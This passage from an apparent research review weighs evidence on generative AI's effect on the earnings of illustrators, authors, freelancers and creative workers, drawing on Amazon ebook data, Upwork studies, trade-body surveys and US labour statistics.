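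Average prices for character drawings fell by 47%, orders more than tripled and total revenue rose by 76%. The paper gives these changes as 64%, 121% and 56%, which are again logarithmic changes presented as percentages. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the completed orders. Zhang and colleagues concluded that artists should embrace AI.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The prices are the lowest amounts that customers offered, and only about a third of orders were completed. The study compares only one affected category with one other, so anything else that raised demand for character drawings that winter would look like an effect of AI. The revenue is also a total for the whole category. An artist who still drew by hand at the same speed would have earned about half as much per order, while one who used AI to finish three times as many orders might have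 earned more. Anyone with an old account counts as an established artist, including people who had never sold a character drawing.

Surveys collect income reports directly from artists, but the results depend on who answers and on what respondents believe caused the change. In an online survey by the Freelance League of Japan, 12% of 24,991 creative workers said they had lost income to generative AI in the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Most of them had lost 10% to 50% of their income, and 2.7% of all respondents had lost more than half. Illustrators made up 54% of the sample and manga artists 15%, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*.

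In spring 2026, the newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association asked about 300 visual creators how AI had affected their income. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*, 22% had lost income to AI in the past year, 9% had gained and 49% had seen no change. The most common explanation for the losses, given by 40%, was that companies had replaced orders with AI, while 24% blamed competitors who used it.

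## Self-published and trade books

Anyone can publish an ebook through Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing at almost no cost and without an editor's approval. Amazon also sells over two thirds of the world's ebooks, so it is the obvious place to look for AI's effect on authors. Using Amazon data, Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that AI books have not displaced established authors, while Chakrabarty and colleagues concluded that AI books are reducing what human-written ones earn. Both can be right, because Reimers and Waldfogel measured how many books authors publish and how much readers gain, while Chakrabarty and colleagues measured revenue per book, and a novelist can publish as often as before while earning less from each novel.

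### Three times as many new ebooks

Reimers and Waldfogel counted about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month on Amazon until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. To find out how many contained AI text, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or a model wrote a passage. They classed a book as AI unless Pangram classified the whole preview as human-written.

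| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI text | New ebooks without it | Readers' gain from the AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | close to zero | 1.29 million | none |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

AI books account for about nine-tenths of the growth in releases since 2022. Growth was fastest in practical non-fiction. Between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025, releases rose ninefold in travel, sevenfold in sports and fivefold in self-help, but only threefold in romance and by less than a third in literature and fiction.

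Most AI books find few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings, adjusted for a book's age, as a stand-in for sales. Within the same category and month of release, an AI book attracted 61% fewer ratings than a human-written one. Much of this gap comes from differences between the authors who use AI and those who don't. In eight smaller categories, more than 40% of newcomers' books from 2023–2025 contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before. When the same author published both kinds, the AI books attracted roughly 30% to 35% fewer ratings.

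For those eight categories, Reimers and Waldfogel had collected every book since 2008, so they could follow authors over time. Authors who started between 2010 and 2022 published at a steady rate until mid-2023 and then sped up. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), reports that these authors kept publishing books without AI text at a steady rate, so the extra books contained AI text. On Pixiv, by contrast, established illustrators posted less after an AI image generator arrived. Novels take longer to make than drawings, so a fall in book output might take longer to appear.

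The estimated gain to readers in consumer surplus, the value buyers get from books beyond what they pay, has shrunk over successive revisions. In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel put the eventual gain at a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, the research bureau that issued the paper, gave about 5% for the books released so far and 10% if releases stayed at their peak. The May revision, the source of the table, compared each year's releases with the same releases minus the AI books and found a 7% gain for 2025. The latest abstract states only that readers gained "modestly". The latest version's title also replaces "Quality" with "Usage", which is more accurate because the number of ratings shows how many people read a book, not how good it is.

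### How far to trust the detector

Both teams rely on Pangram to detect AI text. In its maker's tests, the current version wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI ones. Reimers and Waldfogel's data allow two independent checks. Pangram flagged almost none of the books published between 2020 and 2022, before chatbots could have written them. Assuming that releases would have stayed at their 2022 level without AI, the growth since then implies that 58% of 2025 releases were AI books, close to the 53% that Pangram detected.

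Chakrabarty and colleagues used Pangram on whole novels, chapter by chapter, and calculated the share of passages that it did not label as human-written. A chapter that a person drafted and a chatbot reworked can therefore raise that share. False flags can also affect the results. If each passage had a 0.04% chance of a false flag, a human-written novel of 250 passages would have about a one in ten chance of at least one, which would remove it from the "no AI text" group. The novel would need more than 60 false flags to pass the 25% mark that Chakrabarty and colleagues call "substantial" AI text. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, but it could happen if something about an author's style regularly caused false flags.

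Undetected AI text is a bigger problem for the revenue findings. If some sellers learned to disguise AI-generated novels, the ones that sold poorly would count as human-written and lower that group's average revenue, even if no human author had lost a sale.

The stakes are different when someone uses a detector to judge a single book. The Atlantic reported that Pangram had scored the novel *Daggermouth* as 60% AI, which the computer scientist Mohit Iyyer called "almost statistically impossible" for a wholly human-written book. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI book witch hunt* (2026) reports that the novel's author, H. M. Wolfe, denies using AI and that The Atlantic conceded there was no definitive proof. In March the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* over similar allegations, though Rogelberg notes that its author also denied using AI to write it. In November Kathryn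 O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel, said she had drafts and handwritten notes to prove that she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book after novel*.

Even a detector with an error rate of 0.04% would wrongly flag about 580 of the 1.45 million human-written ebooks of 2025 as AI-generated. An author could lose a contract over such an error, so detection is a new risk to the income of writers who avoid AI.

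### What AI-written novels earn

Chakrabarty and colleagues obtained daily Amazon sales records from one of the five largest publishers. They sampled 14,419 self-published novels, mostly romances, thrillers and fantasy, released between January 2023 and March 2026. None of the books came with a disclosure of whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell it when they use AI-generated text but does not tell customers.

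Novels with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles, 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue in their launch period, so on average they earned about half as much as other books. Novels with 25% to 50% AI text earned nearly as much as the average book, making up 5% of titles and 4.2% of revenue. Those with more than 50% made up 15% of titles but only 7.1% of revenue. The share of sales going to books with more than 25% AI text has risen to about 20%.

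A few of these books sold very well. Before Amazon's cut, customers paid $643,000 for 80,431 copies of one book in its first year, and $1.7 million for eight books published under a single name. Krass reports in *AI-Assisted Writing* that Bill Johns has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. Krass also describes Coral Hart, who used chatbots to publish 200 romances in a year under 21 pen names and sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per book.

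Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), drawing on a Guardian feature, reports Hart as saying that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who release a book at least once a month and that some authors hire more than a dozen ghostwriters. AI gives a single writer a cheaper way to publish that often, but most don't use it this way. Of 824 authors whom Chakrabarty and colleagues followed after their first novel with substantial AI text, 311 published more books per month than before. Amazon also limits uploads, to three titles a day according to Rogelberg and ten a week according to Krass.

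### A 19-fold rise that is partly built in

Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so average revenue per selling book fell by about 54%.

Much of that growth comes from how the sample was drawn. It contains no books published before January 2023, so in the first quarter it includes only that quarter's new releases. By early 2026, it includes thirteen quarters of releases.

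Suppose that AI did not exist, that authors published 1,000 novels every quarter, and that each novel earned $100 in its first quarter and $40 in every later one. Total revenue in the first quarter would be $100,000. In the thirteenth, 13,000 novels would be on sale, and total revenue would be $100,000 from the new ones plus 12 × $40,000 from the rest, or $580,000. Revenue per selling book would have fallen 55%, from $100 to about $45, although nothing in the market had changed.

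The $40 is invented, and sales of real novels may fade faster or slower. But an ordinary decline in sales as books age could produce the whole 54% fall, so the headline figures alone can't show dilution. They do suggest that publishing sped up. Krass reports that the total catalogue grew 38-fold. Steady publishing would have produced 13-fold growth, so the average quarter saw nearly three times as many releases as the first.

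### Comparing books at the same age

Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a comparison that avoids this problem, measuring books at the same age by adding up each one's revenue from preorders and its first 90 days on sale. Among books with no AI text, average revenue fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in seven of the eight genres. The exception was the group that combines fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, where AI text appeared last and was least common.

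Several features of the sample probably make the fall look smaller than it was:

- To qualify, a book had to rank among Amazon's top 1.5 million at some point. A novel from early 2023 had over three years to do so and one from late 2025 only a few months, so the older group should contain more slow starters, which lower its average launch revenue.
- The average leaves out books that sold nothing at launch. If more human-written novels now fail completely, they disappear from the figure.
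- Weaker authors are more likely to take up AI, as Reimers and Waldfogel found. When they do, their books leave the "no AI text" group, which should raise the average of those that remain.

So human-written novels probably did come to earn less at launch, but it is harder to tell whether AI was the cause. In the stock library, Goldberg and Lam could compare ordinary keywords with brand-name ones, where AI images were banned. Amazon has no genre closed to AI, so Chakrabarty and colleagues rely on differences between genres and describe their results as associations. Per-book revenue fell most in the genres where AI text had spread furthest, but with only eight genres, a change in readers' tastes could produce much the same pattern. If fantasy had become more popular, for example, that would also explain why it escaped the decline.

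Lower book prices or readers having less to spend may also have reduced revenue in every genre. Competition from human-written books seems to have grown too, since Reimers and Waldfogel count 1.35 million new human-written ebooks in 2023 and 1.45 million in 2025. The Week's *When bots write books* describes Jess Michaels, who has released 117 historical romances since 1999 and is thinking of giving up publishing because her sales have dropped sharply as AI-powered imitators multiply. Her experience fits the dilution account, though a single author's falling sales can have many causes.

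Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked at the 25 best-selling positions in each genre. Books with no AI text held about 88% of them where AI books were rarest and about 63% where they were most common. Part of that difference is expected, since a larger number of AI books would take more places even if readers chose at random. Still, AI books do reach positions where customers notice them. Chakrabarty told Rogelberg that AI titles also push little-known authors out of the "related books" that Amazon displays. The study could not test this because it had sales ranks but no data on Amazon's recommendations.

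### Readers can gain while authors lose

Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of readers' gain implies a loss for human authors. They calculated the gain with the nested logit, a formula for how buyers divide among competing products, which the earlier example of ten illustrators also used. Working backwards from their published gains with that formula gives AI books about 12% of all use of 2025 releases, close to their 12.1% share of copies sold in the sample of genre novels.

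If total use of new books would be 100 without AI titles, adding those titles raises it to about 107. AI books take 12% of that, or roughly 13, which leaves about 94 or 95 for human-written books. Human-written books therefore lose around 5% of their readers, even though readers as a group are better off. The loss is 3% or 9% under the two other assumptions Reimers and Waldfogel tried about how readily readers swap one book for another. All three losses are calculated from such assumptions, and nobody has observed them directly.

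Reimers and Waldfogel found that the average use of human-written books stayed roughly constant from 2020 to 2025, which is hard to reconcile with falling revenue per book. Their data cover 30 categories and include traditionally published titles, so the average could hide a decline in self-published romance. Revenue also falls when authors cut prices, even if just as many people read their books. Ratings are also a rough guide to sales. In an older set of ebooks, Reimers and Waldfogel found a correlation of nearly 0.4 after a month and 0.6 after about seven months, where 1 would be a perfect match. Sales records are better evidence of authors' incomes, though they cover a narrower part of the market.

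### Kindle Unlimited

Kindle Unlimited divides its pool of subscribers' fees among authors according to pages read. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, which should make it easier for AI books to get readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that in most genres, books with no AI text outsell those with substantial AI text by a wide margin. After adjusting for the amount of AI text in each genre, that lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more books were in Kindle Unlimited. This compares a few genres with a few others, so it can't show that Kindle Unlimited caused the difference.

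The sales records also make it hard to tell how borrowing affects income, because they do not separate loans from purchases. Chakrabarty and colleagues calculated revenue by multiplying every unit by the book's price, so a borrowed $5 novel counts as $5 in revenue even if the reader gives up after two chapters and the author receives only a small payment for those pages. Neither team observed what Amazon paid per page, so whether AI books are diluting the subscription pool remains unmeasured.

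### Phrases from existing books

Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested whether successful AI novels borrow their language from other books. They searched for expressions of at least five words, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. They calculated how much of each novel consisted of such expressions.

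Among the 50 top-earning novels in each group, these rare expressions covered 45.0% of the text in books with substantial AI text and 37.7% in books with none. The gap shrank to about four percentage points among the top 200. In 200 prize-winning or shortlisted literary novels, the expressions covered 19.1% of the text. Most of the overlap therefore seems to come from conventions of popular genre fiction that human authors also use.

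Among AI novels, the share of overlapping text was 7.6 percentage points higher for each tenfold rise in revenue. Human-written novels showed no clear trend, but the difference between the two groups' trends was only borderline statistically significant (a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if there were no real difference).

Krass describes the overlap as copying, which goes further than the evidence supports. Two writers can arrive at the same five words independently, especially in a stock description such as a heroine's nervous stomach. The measure also can't trace a phrase to a particular book. The result is consistent with models having picked up the stock language of popular fiction from thousands of novels, but it doesn't show how much any one novelist contributed. An experiment that fine-tuned a model on one author's books might show that.

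### Traditionally published books

No comparable study has measured revenue for trade books, which publishers sell through ordinary bookshops. Chakrabarty and colleagues sampled self-published novels, apart from a few others included by mistake. Reimers and Waldfogel included all kinds of ebooks but did not report separate results for publishers' titles.

Indirect evidence suggests trade authors have more protection. Reimers and Waldfogel found no AI surge in the records traditional publishers usually leave. US copyright registrations for books and other texts were about 152,000 in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, and new ISBNs, the standard book identifiers, fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024. By Krass's count, however, self-published US titles rose from 2.5 million in 2024 to more than 3.5 million in 2025, when they made up about 85% of all titles. So the flood of new books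 probably kept growing outside the publishing houses.

AI has also had little effect at the top of the market. In Reimers and Waldfogel's data, the 200 most-used new books in each category and month were no more popular in categories where releases had surged. Human authors still dominate the bestseller charts, The Week reports, and bookshops still sell more than digital channels, according to TechCentral.ie's *More than half of new US books now contain AI-generated elements* (2026). Bookshops rarely stock self-published AI titles.

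Advances may hide an effect on authors' incomes for some time, because lower sales would show up only when the publisher offers less for the next book or makes no offer.

Practical non-fiction looks like the most vulnerable part of the trade. Reimers and Waldfogel detected the highest shares of AI text in travel, computing, business and cookery books. The detection company Originality.AI, in a report cited by Rogelberg, flagged 63% of more than 2,000 recent Amazon books on religion as probably machine-written. The only detailed revenue study covers fiction, so nobody knows how much income guidebook and cookbook writers have lost.

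## Commissions and freelance work

Suppose an estate agency pays a freelance writer to describe the houses it has for sale. The descriptions have to be accurate and pleasant to read, but buyers don't care who wrote them, and the agency hasn't promised the writer any work beyond the current order. If the agency starts using a chatbot instead, it can stop ordering from the writer without having to dismiss anyone.

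In many commissions, the client needs a good-enough result, rarely needs a particular person to produce it, and can stop buying at any time. Ordinary employment reacts more slowly to new technology because, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains, contracts are rigid and most jobs combine many tasks. An agency with a staff writer might automate its house descriptions and still need the writer to answer emails and meet clients. Xiang Hui, who studies freelance markets at Washington University in St. Louis, said in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that "there is little friction in this marketplace", so new technology should affect it sooner.

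Online platforms such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer also keep records of the jobs clients post and the contracts they give to freelancers who apply. Researchers can count the posts or contracts month by month, which they can't do for commissions arranged by email.

### The first measurements

Three studies show how clients reacted to early models in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Those models were much weaker than today's.

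Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with people in less affected occupations. They made a separate comparison for freelancers in design, art and image editing, starting from the release of the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022.

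Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts instead of following individual freelancers. They used about 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform they do not name. Their comparison group was "manual-intensive" work, meaning data entry, audio services and video services.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, sorted more than three million posts into 116 groups by the skills clients asked for. With help from the model GPT-4o, they judged whether a non-expert using the first ChatGPT could do each kind of work about as well as a freelancer. They judged this to be true of twelve groups, mostly in writing and translation, and compared these with 45 groups in which the chatbot could give only limited help.

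| Study | What it counted | Writing and translation | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Each freelancer's monthly jobs and earnings | Writing: jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% | Jobs −2.1%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Job posts | Writing −30%; translation left out | Graphic design −18%, 3D modelling −16% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Job posts | All 12 groups −24% | Mostly in the comparison group |

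The 2% and 30% figures differ less than they seem to. Hui and colleagues measured jobs on a roughly logarithmic scale and averaged over all freelancers, including those with no work. Only about one freelancer in eight started a job in a typical month, so a large loss for those few becomes a small average loss. Two of the study's other results are easier to interpret. A writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about a tenth, and writers who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply that writers got roughly 14% fewer jobs.

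The 24% fall is relative to a comparison group in which posts grew by about 17% after ChatGPT's release. Teutloff and colleagues put the outright fall in substitutable work, such as writing, at 7%.

### Which commissions clients dropped

Among writing jobs, posts for short, generic text fell the most. Teutloff and colleagues estimate that posts for "About us" pages fell by 59%, posts for property descriptions and other real estate writing by 52%, and posts for blog writing, the largest group, by 20%. Posts for fiction writing, editing and explainer video scripts did not fall significantly. Estimates for single groups are less reliable than the overall estimate, because some groups were already growing or shrinking before ChatGPT.

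As with the party drawings, withholding work from training would probably not have kept these clients, because ChatGPT could learn to write an "About us" page from millions of others.

Demirci and colleagues left translators out of their study because translators had already faced machine competition for years. Teutloff and colleagues found that job posts for translation between Western European languages still fell by 23% after ChatGPT's release, while those for languages such as Arabic and Hebrew fell less. Chatbots were better at Western languages at the time. Another early study, which Teutloff and colleagues cite, found that translators got fewer jobs and lower pay.

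The evidence on images is weaker. A working-paper version, *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2024), gives each kind of job's share of all posts before and after the new tools arrived, so the estimates can be checked against simple counts. Writing fell from 10.0% of posts to 7.9%, while manual jobs rose from 12.4% to 13.6%. That is a fall in writing of about 29% relative to manual jobs, close to the published figure. But graphic design rose from 22.2% to 24.3%, which is only about 1% less growth than manual jobs had.

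The published 18% is larger because Demirci and colleagues gave each kind of job in each country the same weight. Audio services, with about 1% of posts, counted as much as data entry, with over 8%, and a small country counted as much as a large one. Demand for design may well have fallen in many small markets, but the platform as a whole lost few design jobs relative to the comparison group. The better early evidence of harm to commissioned artists therefore comes from Hui and colleagues, who found that image freelancers lost about as much work as writers.

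### What has happened since

Two newer studies of Upwork include data from 2026. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, followed 49,610 freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from the start of 2021 to March 2026. They scored each line of work by its exposure, the share of its tasks that could be done in half the time or less with a text model. Translation scored highest.

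After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed work fell by 7% relative to unexposed work. The fall was 9.6% over the last four quarters, so the loss was still growing more than three years after the release. These figures have the same weakness as the 2% from Hui and colleagues, because more than half of the quarterly contract counts for individual freelancers were zero. If everyone in a line of work lost the same proportion, the 7% would correspond to a fall of roughly 15% to 20% in contracts. Siddiq and Zhang also could not include anyone who had closed an account before March 2026, so people who gave up entirely are missing.

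Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, measured the share of Upwork job posts for each kind of work. The earlier shares in this table are the later shares minus the changes they report.

| Kind of work | Share of posts, first half of 2025 | Share of posts, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
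| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Freelance writing was still declining quickly in 2026, and illustration more slowly. The data separate illustration from graphic design, which includes slide decks and page layouts, and illustration did worse. Studies that combine the two could miss a loss that falls mainly on illustrators.

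Chin and colleagues also compared how the shares of 63 kinds of work changed on Upwork with how common each kind was in ChatGPT. The pattern fits substitution for 43 of them, which either were relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork or were relatively rare and gained it. The other 20 went the opposite way, and the researchers conclude that there is no simple pattern of substitution. The researchers all work for OpenAI or Upwork, and both companies benefit if people believe that AI and freelancers can thrive together. The comparison's baseline is the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was already out, so it misses the first clients to leave.

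Shares also don't measure the total amount of work. Illustrators lost more than 11% of their commissions if the total number of posts fell, and less if it rose.

### Short jobs, beginners and experts

Clients mainly cut back on small jobs. In the writing and translation groups, Teutloff and colleagues found that posts for jobs of up to three weeks, which had made up about half of the posts in these groups, fell by about 25%. Posts for jobs of between 18 weeks and a year fell by an estimated 6%, which could easily be chance. A longer job usually involves learning what the client wants and keeping many pieces consistent, and the first version of ChatGPT was little help with either.

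Hui and colleagues found that skill offered freelancers little protection. They tried six measures of quality, including past earnings, hourly rate, success rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, and freelancers who scored higher on them did not have smaller losses. There were signs that the most successful freelancers lost more. The paper reports that writers lost an extra 0.5% of jobs for each 1% of additional past earnings. That can't be meant literally, because a writer with double the earnings would then lose an extra half of their jobs, when the average loss was 2%. The 0.5% probably applies to each near-tripling of earnings, which would make the extra loss small.

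Job posts asking for veterans fell by about 26% in the writing and translation groups, compared with 17% for posts open to novices, though the difference may be due to chance. In work where AI helps an expert but can't replace one, such as programming, posts for novices fell by about 15%, while those for more experienced people hardly changed.

Siddiq and Zhang split freelancers into a stronger and a weaker half, based on how much their education, experience and reviews had helped them win work before ChatGPT. In the work most exposed to AI, the stronger half's lead shrank by 6% relative to unexposed work, and by 10% in the last year of data. Siddiq and Zhang think clients expect AI to make everyone's output more alike, and so care less about who does the job.

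Part of that narrowing would happen even if AI took the same share of everyone's contracts. If everyone lost a fifth, a freelancer with ten contracts would lose two and one with none would lose nothing, so the gap between them would shrink from ten to eight. The same reasoning applies to the signs in the earlier study that top freelancers lost more. The evidence supports the claim that good freelancers were not spared, but it doesn't show that they lost a larger share of their work.

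### Fees and competition for the remaining jobs

Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per post in writing and translation rose by about 22% relative to the comparison group, because roughly the same number of people were applying for fewer jobs. Clients' stated budgets fell by an estimated 12%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change, and the data do not include what clients eventually paid.

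Demirci and colleagues found that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and better paid. This doesn't necessarily mean that freelancers earn more, because average pay rises when the lowest-paid jobs disappear first, even if no job pays more than before. Suppose clients offer six jobs at $50 and four at $200, an average of $110. If they give four of the $50 jobs to a chatbot, the average rises to $150, but freelancers' total income falls from $1,100 to $900.

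More recent evidence suggests pressure on prices. In the last year of Siddiq and Zhang's data, work in the most exposed categories shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and the lead of the more expensive half shrank by about 8%. The two price groups had started closer together than the strong and weak profiles, so the simpler explanation accounts for less of this shift.

AI speeds up freelance work, which gives clients one reason to expect lower fees. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is based on interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers. One of them, the graphic designer Mostafizur Rahman, said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI can now make one in 15 minutes at most. A client who knows this is unlikely to keep paying for several days of work. Of the 30 freelancers, 16 said AI was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 of those 16 used it themselves.

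### What illustrators and photographers report

Platform data leave out most of the commissions that British illustrators live on, such as book covers and magazine pictures that art directors order directly. Surveys by trade bodies are the main source on those commissions.

Of the 549 illustrators who responded to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose generative AI, up from 32% in 2025. More than half said their illustration income had fallen over the past year, and 22% said it had more than halved. The association also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Beijing News (新京报), summarises the results from a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller.

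Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, more than half put their loss over the past year at £2,500 or more, 40% at £5,000 or more and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The summary gives no average, but these estimates imply a median loss between £2,500 and £5,000 and a mean of at least about £3,500. For comparison, the median self-employed income of artists who spend most of their working time on art was £12,500 in CREATe's 2024 report.

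AI has also changed the commissions that remain. Of the 549 illustrators, 62% had received AI images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw one; 31% had felt pressure to lower their fees and 27% to work faster. Among illustrators who consider themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% reported lost work, compared with 36% of the others.

Photographers report even more losses. In the Association of Photographers' 2026 survey, 58% of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI (Videomaker, *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*). Nearly 90% also said they were not interested in licensing their pictures for AI training (PetaPixel, *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, 2026).

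### What a survey can and can't show

About 600 of the photographers' association's 3,000 members replied to the survey, and around 350 of them reported losing a commission. People who have lost work have more reason to reply. The share of all members who lost a commission would be 12% if none of those who didn't reply had lost one, and 92% if all of them had. The real figure is presumably well inside that range, but the survey alone isn't enough to narrow it.

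An invitation to respond can also affect the answers. The Association of Illustrators' 2026 call for responses, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, listed reduced fees, shorter deadlines and style imitation as effects that illustrators were already seeing, and said it wanted evidence to put before decision-makers. The illustrators' and photographers' associations, the Society of Authors and two other bodies also published a joint report. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the report warns that AI is already costing creators their livelihoods, and its publishers gathered in London to press their case. Campaigning attracts respondents who already agree with the campaign, though that doesn't make their answers false.

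Respondents may not know why a job disappeared. A client who writes "we've gone in a different direction" might have used a generator, hired someone cheaper or run out of money. Illustrators can therefore blame AI for losses it didn't cause, or overlook work they lost to it because the client never contacted them. The illustrators' report warns against blaming AI for all of their difficulties, since the economy is weak and clients have been cutting creative budgets for years.

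The rise from 32% to 46% is also hard to interpret. If the surveys asked whether illustrators had *ever* lost work to AI, the share would rise as long as more of them lost work for the first time, even if losses were slowing. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of illustrator, too.

Surveys also have no comparison group, so the illustrators' survey can't show how many would have lost income in 2026 without AI. A platform study can at least compare freelancers with similar ones in less affected work. Survey results also depend on the exact question. The two Japanese surveys described earlier asked about lost income over the past year instead of lost jobs, and the figures were 12% and 22%.

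### Where platform data and surveys agree

Platform data and surveys both suggest that clients are replacing some commissions with AI, that the losses have continued into 2026, and that the people still working face pressure on fees. Surveys also cover things platforms rarely record, such as clients who send an AI picture and ask for a better version.

Among the association's respondents, 46% had lost work, while illustration's share of Upwork posts fell by only 11% in a year. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. Suppose 100 illustrators each expect ten commissions a year, and clients give a random 6% of all commissions to AI. About 46 of the illustrators will lose at least one commission, though the group loses only 6% of its work.

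The loss estimates suggest that the real damage is larger than in that example. An artist earning the £12,500 median who lost £2,500 would lose about a fifth of that income, although the illustrators who could estimate their losses may have been the ones who lost most. The two markets also differ. An art director commissioning a book cover may want a particular style, while a client on Upwork often just needs a picture.

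The sharpest disagreement concerns photographers. Siddiq and Zhang's exposure score for photography is 0.02, nearly the lowest possible, because it counts only tasks that a text model can speed up. The study's nearly unaffected comparison group therefore includes photographers who lose commissions to image generators, so the study underestimates the losses of writers and translators.

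## Jobs and wages across the creative occupations

National statistics cover far more of the people who earn money from art and writing than freelance platforms and trade surveys do. Two studies of US statistics seem to support opposite conclusions about AI, but both can be right because one measured pay and the other measured the number of jobs. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little sign that AI had lowered the earnings of people in artistic occupations. Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, counted more than 200,000 jobs lost from media and arts businesses in four years.

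### Artists with more and less exposure

Makridis, a researcher at Arizona State University and the polling company Gallup, ranked artistic occupations by exposure, meaning the share of tasks that a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could do or help with. He published the final version of his study in the Journal of Cultural Economics in 2026. In *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, he gives scores of about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for special effects artists and animators, about 0.50 for art directors, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers.

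He then ran an event study on data from 2017 to 2024. This is a form of difference-in-differences that estimates the gap between groups separately for each year. One dataset comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey that asks employers about their payroll staff. The other is the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, which surveys households and so includes the self-employed.

In the employers' survey, earnings in the more exposed occupations did slightly better than in the less exposed ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some highly exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023. In the household survey, more exposed artists earned modestly more in 2023, but part of that gain had faded by 2024. They also worked longer hours from 2022 on.

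The longer hours make the earnings result less reassuring. If an artist's earnings rise by 2% while hours rise by 6%, for example, pay per hour falls by nearly 4%. The rise in hours began in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have started it, and whatever started it may also have affected earnings in later years.

The employers' survey reflects change slowly because the BLS builds each year's figures from six half-yearly rounds. Half of the rounds behind the May 2024 figures took place before ChatGPT's release. Makridis told the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* that the standard errors, which measure how imprecise the estimates are, were high. He called the findings "somewhat positive" and said they cover only the early days of generative AI. Estimates this imprecise may miss a loss of a few per cent, such as the 5.2% fall in earnings that Hui and colleagues found among writers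 on Upwork.

The 2023 Hollywood strikes could bias the comparison in either direction. Actors, who have a low exposure score, stopped work for nearly four months, and their lost income makes the more exposed artists look better off. But screenwriters were also on strike, and directors, who score around 0.50, lost work too.

The index also measures the wrong threat for some artists, because it scores what a language model can do and illustrators compete with image generators. Siddiq and Zhang's exposure score has the same weakness.

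### Jobs lost in creative industries

Politano, who writes an economics newsletter, used BLS counts of payroll jobs to show that media lost 200,000 jobs over four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. He found media losses this large and long-lasting only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The film and television industry lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of its workforce, and written publishing lost more than 70,000.

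Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, counted 189,000 jobs lost using BLS data, close to Politano's figure. Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told Gioino he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right. Film and sound recording lost 120,000 jobs, or 27%, between August 2022 and August 2026. Broadcasting and streaming lost about 29,000, and newspaper, magazine and book publishers lost about 40,000 by 2025. Performing arts and spectator sports gained about 67,000.

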